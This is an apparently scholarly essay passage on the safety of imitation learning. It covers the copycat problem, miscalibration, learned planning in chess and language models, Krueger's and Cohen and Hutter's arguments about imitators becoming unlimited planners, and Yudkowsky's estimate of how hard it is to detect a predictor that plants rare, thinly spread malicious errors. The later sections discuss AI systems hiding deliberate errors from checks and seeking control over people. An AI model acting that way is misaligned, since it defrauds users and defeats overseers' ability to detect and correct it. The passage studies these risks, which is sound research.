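The most common misleading cue is probably the demonstrator's own previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call reliance on this cue the copycat problem. For example, a driver waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. An imitator that always repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the switch from brake to accelerator, but if it were driving the car itself, it would never leave the light.

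Wen and colleagues expected the problem when people's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can work out the previous action from what it sees, which two successive camera frames often allow. They tested this on six simulated robots, giving the imitators joint positions from the last two moments but no speeds. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six robots, its error was lower on the imitator's actions than on the expert's, by a factor of about three to nearly 40. A walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

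Their repair penalised the imitator for keeping information about the previous action, except where that information also helped to predict the next one. It raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296, about half the expert's 2,428. In a hopping robot, the main part of the repair alone more than doubled the reward, even though it increased the squared error in predicting the expert's recorded actions about tenfold.

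Diffusion policies, a newer type of robot controller that produces a sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise, have nearly the opposite fault. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that older controllers repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did, but that diffusion policies' actions depended on their own earlier actions 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did. Training the diffusion policies to predict past as well as future actions brought this dependence close to the human level. They then succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that required memory, where existing methods had failed completely. The copycat problem therefore depends on the training method, and some imitators are less persistent than the people they copy.

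### Confidence without the knowledge

Removing misleading cues doesn't help if the demonstrator acted on something the imitator cannot see. Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) that the imitator will then copy the demonstrator's confidence without having the knowledge behind it.

Suppose clients write to ask whether their payment has arrived. For 2% of letters the ledger is unavailable, and the clerk offers to check later. For the rest, the clerk checks the ledger and answers correctly, replying "arrived" in 70% of cases and "not arrived" in 30%. An imitator trained only on the letters never sees the ledger, so it can't tell these cases apart. It predicts the clerk's replies best by offering to check 2% of the time and otherwise saying "arrived" in 70% of replies and "not arrived" in 30%, regardless of the truth. Of these definite replies, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%,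 are false.

 (The 70% and 30% are shares of the letters that get a definite reply.)

This imitator has reached the lowest training loss possible with the information it has. Compared with a clerk who can see the ledger, however, its divergence is 0.61 nats per definite reply. Gao explains the result with the rule for averaging over an unknown fact h:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

Producing a reply x with probability P(x) is equivalent to guessing h at random and then acting as though one had observed it. The clerk rarely offers to check because the clerk rarely needs to, and the imitator offers just as rarely even though it always needs to check.

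The same thing can happen when nothing is hidden. If an imitator is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies, it will still use a calculator only as often as that person did. An imitator that knows more than the person it copies will instead collect information it doesn't need. Gao thinks this is usually less dangerous, though it can hide the imitator's abilities.

Gao links the argument to GPT-2 and GPT-3 making up facts, and expected the problem to persist in much more capable imitators because cloning does not train them to match their confidence to their own knowledge. The argument applies most directly to base models. Reward training can penalise overconfidence, but it can also teach a model to exploit flaws in the reward, and Gao notes that the usual KL penalty penalises useful corrections to confidence as much as any other change. Made-up facts may also come from copying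 writers who were mistaken or invented things, rather than from missing information.

When the imitator plays the clerk, its errors don't serve anyone, though they can look like lies because it states them confidently. In half of them it tells a client who has paid that the money is missing, and in the other half it tells a client who hasn't paid that the money has arrived. A clerk who lied to get more money would make only the first kind of error. Showing the imitator the ledger would also test this, because it would remove errors caused by missing information but not errors that serve an aim.

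### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters reach correct answers to problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one part of the network at a time with its activity on a different problem to see how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the important parts identified this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

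In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each type of calculation. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but many rules together favour 158 over other answers. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

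To check that the model used the rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems the rule applied to, and fell less on other problems. In training checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the rule categories themselves, and that models reading numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

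*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes something more like an algorithm in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, and add by combining angles. On a circle with ten positions, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 follows a narrow rule and also picks out one position on a circle. Neither account describes the column-by-column method that people learn at school.

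### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits accurately has learned the law that governs them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples. Its force predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not involve distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds.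 The network's predictions clearly did not follow a single correct law, but the five formulas don't necessarily mean that it contained five laws, since a formula search will return something even for irregular predictions.

When networks were trained on the board game Othello, about 90% or more of their preferred moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues then trained one of them to reconstruct the board, and it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept roughly as much information about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

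*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) later suggested that the failure with orbits depends on how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training to stop errors from accumulating. When the network received only the last two positions, probes recovered the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999.

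When the network was given 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit at about 0.998. That network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler might have done before Newton. It also predicted better than the network that represented the force. This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't show which rule a network has learned, and that a small change in design can determine the rule. However, the two studies used different tests, and a probe can find the force in a network that would still fail to apply it to a new task.

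The question raised by the simulated planets also arises for models that imitate people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur, a model trained on human responses in psychology experiments, is a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". In one of these experiments, a two-step choice task, people differ in how much they plan ahead, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur reproduces the spread of strategies. This match in behaviour does not establish that Centaur plans. By contrast, *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) reports that probes found information inside a robot control model about how the robot's situation changes from one step to the next, and that more training computation strengthened it. As with the maze-walking model, the probe results are not enough to show that the network plans.

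### When a cue becomes a target

Shortcuts make an imitator brittle, and sometimes alien. It may stay stopped at a green light because it was stopped a moment ago, which no person would do. But shortcuts usually make an imitator less goal-directed, because a rule tied to a cue does not adjust when its usual result fails to follow. A driver whose brakes fail will try the handbrake or steer into a hedge to avoid hitting a pedestrian. An imitator that brakes in response to a brake light has no connection between that rule and the pedestrian's safety, so it has no reason to try anything else if the car doesn't stop.

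Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, and a lamp is lit on the same side as the cheese in 95% of the recordings. A copy that follows the lamp gets the cheese 95% of the time in similar conditions, so its goal-directedness score for seeking cheese is 0.49 nats, compared with 0.69 for the mouse. If an experimenter lights the lamp at random, the copy's score for cheese falls to zero. Its score for going to the lamp is 0.69, which looks like a new aim, but if the copy has only learned to turn towards the light, a wall in front of the lamp will stop it.

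A shortcut can still make an imitator more dangerous if it weakens a restraint but not the behaviour being restrained. Suppose clerks stop chasing clients for payment when they are seriously ill, and nearly all of those clients mention a hospital. An imitator might learn to stop only when it sees the word "hospital", and so keep pressing a dying client who is being cared for at home. The effect on that client is similar to that of a stronger desire for payment, although the imitator has not acquired one.

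The main exception is when some process selects actions because they produce the cue. The robot that pulls horizontally when it sees a white background has no tendency to look for white backgrounds. But if training rewarded it for having white in view, it could learn to pursue white as a goal, turning its camera towards the nearest white wall and moving around whatever blocked the view.

Developers could reward a misleading cue by accident if they learn the reward function from people's judgements. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from human preferences picked up misleading cues, even with large numbers of comparisons. An imitator that learned the same cue would only respond to it, but training on the reward would favour actions that produced the cue. A planner inside the imitator could also favour them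 if it scored actions by the cue.

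## Planners learned as a model of human decisions

An imitator that relies on shortcuts misses the reasoning behind people's actions. Another imitator could learn that people plan but get some detail of their planning wrong. It would be goal-directed because it plans as people do, but it might look further ahead than they do or lack a limit that keeps their ambitions modest. David Krueger's short post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes this danger.

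### A copy without the limits

Krueger starts with a learner that can represent many kinds of rule and prefers simple ones. If it learns from human decisions, it should closely approximate the process that produces them, which includes planning. A program that works out which action will probably bring in the money is much shorter than a list of what a clerk did in a million situations, so a preference for simplicity favours the program.

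Krueger argues that the learner will probably not find exactly the right process, so imitation might produce a planner whose aims differ from ours. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals, such as gaining money or influence, which are useful for almost any purpose.

In his example, a person plans over a limited period, or gains only a limited amount of satisfaction from any outcome, and the copy lacks the limit. Suppose the clerk can spend a week chasing overdue invoices, which brings in $10,000 at once. Or the clerk can spend it persuading clients to let the firm take money directly from their accounts, which brings in nothing this month and an extra $1,000 in every later month. A clerk who looks six months ahead compares $10,000 with $5,000 and chases the invoices. A copy that looks twelve months ahead compares $10,000 with $11,000 and persuades the clients. If the copy has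 no limit and values later money as much as money now, it will prefer any lasting source of income to any single payment, however large.

Removing a limit on satisfaction makes long shots attractive. Suppose the clerk has a monthly target of $100,000 and doesn't care about anything above it. A safe method brings in exactly $100,000, and a reckless scheme has a 1% chance of bringing in $1 billion. The scheme is worth $1,000 to the clerk (1% of $100,000) but $10 million to a copy without the limit.

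Both copies seek payment, as the clerk does, so these are cases of harder pursuit. But they use methods the clerk would not consider, and the first copy has acquired a tendency to seek permanent control over other people's accounts.

Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters and gave three reasons for doubt. People may base their decisions on information the imitator lacks, in which case what it learns may be very different from their planning. Mistakes in the imitation may be fairly harmless. And developers could choose a type of model that cannot plan.

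He also noted that the demonstrator need not be human, provided that long-term planning describes its decisions well. In a later addition, he summarised the post as an argument that imitating a planner is especially likely to produce mesa-optimisation. When a critic took him to mean that the copy would plan roughly as people do, he replied that he was worried about *superhuman* planning, because it is probably simpler to describe. A description of human planning has to include the ways people forget, simplify and give up.

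### Optimal planning and human planning

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger and to five other arguments that very capable imitators could cause human extinction. They think capable reinforcement learning agents with long-term goals pose such a risk. But they argue that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor imitation of a person. They therefore expect any argument that imitation leads to such control to contain a mistake.

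They call Krueger's argument the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument" and restate it in four steps. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". The simpler idea will best describe some of an imitator's data. The imitator will then act optimally in similar situations. The optimal way to achieve X usually includes taking control of humanity so that nothing gets in the way. This claim is stronger than the one in Krueger's post, where the copy is only slightly wrong, but it fits his later clarification.

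Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. People sometimes try very hard, such as when they spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they behave nothing like a planner that would take over the world to be safe. An imitator capable of taking over the world should be able to notice the difference. Cohen and Hutter think the argument is appealing because it switches between ordinary human diligence, which is close to the data, and ruthless optimisation, which is dangerous, as if they were the same kind of competence.

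People might happen to act optimally in a few kinds of situation, but Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to explain all its data at once. A rule that says "do what a person would do, except in situations A, B and C, where you should do whatever is optimal for X, Y and Z" is oddly cumbersome. No one could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions either, because people generally can't recognise them.

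They also consider a version that they don't attribute to Krueger, in which the descriptions of a human planner and an unlimited one might differ so little that a learner could settle on the wrong one by accident. They answer that an advanced learner will probably make a small change if it leads to a better explanation of the data.

### How many decisions it takes

A learner that prefers simplicity can give each program an initial weight that halves with every additional bit of length. Suppose a planner with no limit on its horizon is 20 bits shorter than one with the clerk's limit, because it needs no stopping rule. The unlimited planner then starts with 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight.

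Suppose also that the two planners predict the same choice in 999 decisions out of 1,000. In the remaining one, the limited planner gives the far-sighted option a probability of 0.1 and the other option 0.9, and the unlimited planner reverses these figures. If the clerk really has the limit, each such decision provides on average

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

of evidence for it. About eight of these decisions cancel the 20-bit advantage, and the records will contain eight after about 8,000 decisions in total.

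| Recorded decisions | Decisions that distinguish the planners | Typical odds |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 for the unlimited planner |
| 1,000 | 1 | 180,000 to 1 for the unlimited planner |
| 8,000 | 8 | About even |
| 20,000 | 20 | 1.8 billion to 1 for the limited planner |

Real datasets contain far more than 20,000 decisions, so on these assumptions Cohen and Hutter are right. The first row favours Krueger, because if no recorded decision distinguishes the planners, the simpler one keeps its advantage however much data the developers collect. A small change that would correct the horizon doesn't help either, because the corrected planner explains the records no better.

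Human records probably include decisions that reveal people's limited horizons. People make such decisions constantly, for example when they spend money they will need later or write off a debt because it is a nuisance to collect. A planner with no limits would therefore make wrong predictions about ordinary office life long before it had an opportunity to do anything drastic.

Errors last longer the less they change recorded behaviour. If the copy's horizon is only somewhat too long, so that it gives the clerk's usual choice a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, each distinguishing decision provides only 0.05 bits. Cancelling a 20-bit advantage would then take about 380 such decisions, or 380,000 records. This pattern supports Krueger's own suggestion that the remaining mistakes may be harmless.

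The objection that exceptions are cumbersome is weaker when there is a lot of data. Suppose clerks always add up a column of figures correctly, but the imitator's general model of clerks expects a mistake one time in ten. An exception that specifies the correct total saves log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, per sum. If the exception takes 30 bits to describe, it saves that much after about 200 sums. An imitator could therefore collect many routines that perform better than its general model of people. But an exact adding routine has no planning horizon and seeks no outcome in the world, so Krueger's argument would require an exception that contains a planner, in a kind of situation where people plan almost perfectly.

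A rule that applies the human limit in familiar situations but drops it in some new one also fits all the records. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes similar longer programs. If such a rule is 20 bits longer than one that always applies the limit, a pure imitator would follow it about once in every million times the new situation arose, though reward training could make that far more common.

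A reader of Cohen and Hutter's article objected that nobody knows what people would do with the power to dominate everyone else, and that some people would probably use it. This is a fair criticism of their claim that domination would be a poor imitation. But if the imitated people really would use such power, the copy that used it would be accurate, and the danger would come from the people it learned from. (The same reader still thought imitation was probably safe, because imitators seemed unlikely to acquire such powers.)

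A critic had argued that the data immediately rule out dangerously powerful planners, since nobody in the records takes over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was, because he was imagining a neural network rather than an ideal learner that weighs every hypothesis. He thought a network might learn that people plan before it learned their limits, which would leave a dangerous interval. In the example above, that interval would last for thousands of decisions, a small part of any large training run. It would be dangerous if someone used the network during that time, or if the planner found a way to survive the rest of training, as in the separate scenario of deceptive alignment.

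### A plan that nobody carries out

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2023, that if a system can simulate a human reasoning about how to achieve something, then the ability to reason that way is somewhere inside the system. Cohen and Hutter call this the "Rational Subroutine Argument". They add that the reasoning part will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and will control them, which is the step the argument needs to reach a dangerous conclusion.

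They again reply, in part, that to predict people an imitator needs the slightly lazy reasoning that people do, not reasoning that would use every available resource.

They also describe a planning routine, which receives a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what each action leads to, and returns a plan. For example, it might work out which keystrokes would send the emails and bank payments needed to have some computers manufactured. No computers are made until something sends the emails. The routine only writes values to the memory of the machine it runs on, and the imitator uses those values to predict what a person would type.

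A planning routine could have direct effects if its available actions were to write values into that same memory, because producing the plan would then carry it out. But Cohen and Hutter argue that this kind of planning would not help to imitate a person, so the need to imitate people gives no reason to expect it.

This is a good answer to the fear that part of the imitator would pursue goals of its own, but it doesn't answer Krueger. If a firm connects the imitation clerk to its email, the system will carry out the plan, because that is what the firm wants it for. If the imitator has learned the wrong planning horizon for the clerk, it will send the emails that a clerk with that horizon would send, even if no part of it has goals of its own. Whether the horizon is wrong still depends on which decisions the training records contain.

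### Many goals for the same behaviour

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour leaves open what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They divide a person into a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

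p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. Even observers who know exactly what the clerk would do in every situation therefore can't work out what the clerk wants unless they assume something about how the clerk plans. The four descriptions below all produce identical behaviour. The last column shows what would happen if a flawless planner took over the reward function in each description.

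| What the clerk wants | How the clerk plans | Behaviour with a flawless planner |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fairly well, with human flaws | Gets paid more often |
| To avoid payment | Exactly the wrong way round, with the same flaws | Avoids payment |
| Nothing | Always does what the clerk does | No reason to prefer any action |
| To do exactly what the clerk does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The same as before |

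Simplicity does not single out the first description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. The second description only adds two minus signs to the first, so the two are about equally simple. The third and fourth need only the policy and a few extra instructions. Any description that yields the policy must contain nearly all the information in it, so these two are close to the shortest possible.

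The sensible description is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each human choice falls short of what the person wants, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits affected how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of human bias would have to include such details, and people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's other results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could always invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

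They conclude that inferring goals from behaviour requires *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is the noisy-choice model, in which people usually choose what they value more. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is similarly ambiguous, because it does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

The ambiguity is harmless if the imitator keeps the planner and the reward function together, because all four descriptions then lead to the same actions. It matters when something improves the planner alone, such as removing a limit on its planning horizon. Depending on which description the imitator had learned, the same improvement could make it pursue its existing aim harder, make it pursue a new aim, or leave its behaviour unchanged.

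It also makes it harder to distinguish pursuing the same aims more effectively from having different aims. Suppose the clerk stops chasing debts after three months. The clerk may want the money but not look far enough ahead to see that persisting would recover more of it, or may see this and stop out of kindness. A copy that never stops is a more effective version of the first clerk, but it has lost one of the second clerk's aims. Even thirty years of perfect records would not by themselves show which clerk it was.

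### Look-ahead in a chess network

Krueger's first step is to predict that a network trained to imitate a planner will learn to plan. Some evidence for this now comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is a strong engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program, which tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers. It chooses each move in a single pass through those layers, yet its Lichess rating is still above 2600.

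They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Then, much as Nikankin and colleagues did with arithmetic, they replaced the network's activity for one square at a time with its activity in a slightly altered position. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing the activity for that square in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Among most other squares, even the largest effect in each puzzle averaged the equivalent of a cut from 50% to 37%.

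Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the immediate move. They cut it by setting to zero one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

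These experiments followed only one line of play, so they did not establish that the network compares different lines, as a planner would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

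The network learned by imitating the search output of an earlier version of the engine, not human games. The search program does little except plan, whereas human players also rely on habit and make careless mistakes, so a network trained on their games would benefit less from learning look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues add that look-ahead may be more useful in chess than in most activities.

### When habit overrides the planner

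A planner inside a network doesn't necessarily control what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity in each of Leela's layers into a choice of move. They found thousands of puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the network's final choice was wrong. Many of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate within a few moves.

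Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as it does in the puzzles the network solves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. To test whether this caused the failures, the researchers adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles.

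They also found that the search program would have devoted an average of 93% of its exploration to the right move, so the network's failure is an imitation error. The positions had probably never occurred in training. In them, the network was less inclined to follow a plan through than the search program it had copied, because a cautious habit that usually works overrode the calculation.

This is the opposite of the error that Krueger fears, though the evidence comes from one network and one game. But a small adjustment was enough to make look-ahead determine the network's moves again, much as retraining Maia-2's last layer recovered moves that the network had apparently been too weak to find. If an imitator's restraint consists of habits that override a capable planner, further training could remove the habits and leave the planner.

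Researchers could test Krueger's argument directly by using a demonstrator with a known limit, such as a chess program that never looks more than three moves ahead. They could train networks on the program's games, leaving out every position in which looking further ahead would have changed its move, and then test the networks on those positions. The results would support the argument if the networks looked further ahead than the program, and count against it if they stopped at three moves or chose moves by habit. Researchers could also add the missing positions back a few at a time to measure how many it takes to teach the limit.

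### Planned rhymes

Some language models plan some words in advance, even though they write one word at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" had become active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers inserted a different planned word at the line break in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the new line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

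According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a model plans in this sense only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. A successful probe for the later word is not enough, because later text can be very predictable without a plan, as when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

Researchers tested whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead by giving them sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to represent the word "accountant" in advance. Of the five sizes studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off the features for the planned word made the models do worse on sentences that required "an", while amplifying those features greatly improved models that had failed on such sentences.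 The effect was close to zero for sentences that required "a", which is the more common article and the models' default.

In couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found little planning far ahead. Larger models often identified a rhyme early but seldom prepared the rest of the line for it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models. In all three, they could read the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used this information when it wrote the next line. The others continued to rely on the word they had to rhyme with.

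*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting planning in 23 open models, the smallest with a billion parameters. The findings may disagree partly because the experiments test different things. In *What's the plan?*, altering the models' activity to push them towards a different target word also changed the words leading up to it. This suggests that a model can work towards a target it is given, but it may not often set such targets itself. Hanna and Ameisen's results fit this explanation, since pushing models towards particular words also brought out some planning in ordinary prose.

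Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had also undergone post-training, so their planning may not come only from imitation.

### How far ahead a network can look

The planning that researchers have found inside networks covers short distances: a word, a line of verse or a few chess moves. The same is true of the maze-walking model that Arghal and colleagues studied. Their best probe predicted the model's next move 66% of the time, but got all of its next five moves right only 7% of the time and all of its next seven 4% of the time. Random guesses would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, so the model's activity contains a little information about a longer route.

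This casts doubt on Krueger's assumption that a planner without limits is simpler than a limited one. The unlimited planner is shorter to write down, because a program that repeats a step for ever doesn't need code to count and stop. But a network with a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step for ever. Each additional step of look-ahead uses more of its layers, so a short horizon is easier for it to compute than a long one. If networks tend to learn what is easy for them to compute rather than what is short to write down, the 20-bit advantage in the example might belong to the limited planner, but nobody has measured this.

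A system can get around the restriction in two ways. First, a model that writes out its reasoning can read what it has written and continue from there, which gives it the missing loop. Second, a system that has learned that certain things are good to have can act as if it were far-sighted without looking far ahead. Chess players value a queen without working out how it will win the game, and people value money similarly. An imitator that learned from people how much to value money and influence could overvalue them without doing any long-range planning. To correct that error, its training data would have to include enough cases in which people turned down the chance to have more of them.

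## Errors selected by an optimiser inside the imitator

In Krueger's argument, a planner inside the imitator makes errors because it models people slightly inaccurately. A planner could also have an aim of its own. It might predict people accurately while that served the aim, and make an error when an error would serve it better.

Such errors could be rare and still do great harm. Suppose a model imitating a clerk writes ten million letters and gets one in a million wrong. If the ten errors are random, most will only confuse the client. But if a planner inside the model chooses them, they could move the firm's largest balances into someone else's account.

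If the planner made an error with certainty in a situation that the records cover, training would penalise it heavily, because the imitator would have given the clerk's real action a probability of zero. But the planner could keep the penalty small by giving the wrong letter a tiny probability in many situations, so that chance would determine whether and when it was chosen. Or it could make the error only in a situation that the records don't contain, where training wouldn't penalise it.

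### A million samples for odds of e to 1

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano published by MIRI, Yudkowsky estimated how hard it would be to catch thinly spread errors. Christiano's proposed assistant would consist of many imitated people, and Yudkowsky imagined them sending each other about a quadrillion messages. He supposed that an attacker could corrupt the result through a billion of these messages, and that for each of the billion, a dishonest predictor gave a planted alternative a one-in-a-million probability. On average, about 1,000 planted messages would then appear among the quadrillion.

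The predictor has to take this probability from the genuine messages, so it gives each of them 0.0001% less than an honest predictor would. Let q be the honest predictor's probability for the message that a real person turns out to write. One comparison with a real person then shifts the odds towards the honest predictor by

ln [ q / (0.999999 × q) ] ≈ 0.000001 nats

After a million samples, the odds against the dishonest predictor are only e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. It takes seven million to reach about 1,000 to 1. Yudkowsky then doubled the figure to 14 million because, out of a million predictors, about a thousand dishonest ones could gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage by gambling on chance events and winning. Each sample was a person thinking for a day, so 14 million samples would be about 38,000 years of work. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that every dishonest predictor would need its own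 14 million samples.

This calculation compares two predictors on the same messages. A developer who watched only the average penalty would find the error much harder to detect. In the example of the clerk who writes, telephones or waits, the developer would need about 300 billion records to distinguish a difference of a millionth of a nat from chance variation in the average.

Christiano's best guess was that a roughly constant number of samples per dishonest predictor would be enough. He called this a tricky maths problem and did not give a method. Yudkowsky added that he could perhaps reduce the number by training a second network to tell the predictor's messages from real ones. Yudkowsky's estimate therefore describes one simple way of checking, and other ways may need far fewer samples.

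Developers can save samples when errors are concentrated. If a predictor makes a definite error in one situation out of a million, random checks will take about a million samples to find it, but a single check in that situation will expose it. Developers can look for such situations by comparing predictors with each other. Such comparisons don't expose Yudkowsky's predictor, because it never deviates much in any one situation.

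Comparing predictors also requires having several. Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of Christiano's plan to involve training a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one was faithful, and discarding those that failed tests against real people. Christiano agreed that a millionfold increase in cost would be fatal, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would be. He had considered representing the million predictors implicitly, without running each one, but by the time of the exchange he was "quite pessimistic" about this, partly because he thought a million would not be enough.

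This becomes harder if no predictor is exact. Suppose an honest but inaccurate predictor loses 0.001 nats per sample, while a dishonest but more accurate one loses only a millionth of a nat per sample, all of it from its planted messages. After a million samples, the evidence favours the dishonest predictor by e⁹⁹⁹ to 1. Yudkowsky saw no way to make the scheme work for imperfect imitations. Christiano thought this was probably another solvable maths problem.

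### A subsystem that directs attention

Yudkowsky's estimate assumes that the dishonest predictor exists. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct three arguments about how one might arise, and reply to each. The arguments and replies are all about what could happen inside an imitator, and none is based on a planner observed in a system trained only to imitate.

Yudkowsky made the earliest argument in 2008. A predictor can better predict what a clerk will write if it chooses what to think about, such as the client's payment history or the clerk's mood. A very good predictor might therefore contain a part that chooses which computations to run, with accurate prediction as its goal. Yudkowsky argues that this part would try to gain control over people, since most goals are easier to reach with more resources and no interference. The part would be an upstream optimiser, meaning that its optimising produces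 the imitation.

Cohen and Hutter first answer that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, which gives the optimiser little reason to take over anything. Their main reply is that, until each prediction is finished, the optimiser's choices have had visible effects only inside the program. The belief that they affect nothing else therefore fits everything the optimiser has encountered, and adding effects on the outside world makes the belief more complicated without making it fit better.

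Predicting people may require knowing a lot about the world, including its computers, but Cohen and Hutter argue that knowing what happens is different from knowing what would happen after a different choice. For example, a complete record of a railway's trains doesn't include what would have happened if a signalman had pulled another lever. To plan in the outside world, the part would have to link each of its possible choices to the state of one particular computer on Earth, and its task doesn't require that link.

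An unusual computation might affect the outside world by disturbing the hardware, as in Yudkowsky's example of a cube solver that transmits phone signals. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely to happen by accident, because engineers design computers to prevent it. They also think a part that believes it has no outside effects would not try to cause any.

This is a strong reply for an imitator that learns from fixed records, because nothing it computes can change the next record. It is weaker for one that keeps learning while in use, because its actions affect what people do next, and some actions make people easier to predict. The optimiser inside it would then have evidence of its effects on the outside world, although something would still have to make it optimise for later predictions as well as the current one.

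### Intelligent beings who produce the data

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, a weighting called the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a very short program can describe a universe with simple laws in which beings with preferences evolve. The program must also specify which part of that universe to read as its output. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, this could be one cell sampled at regular intervals.

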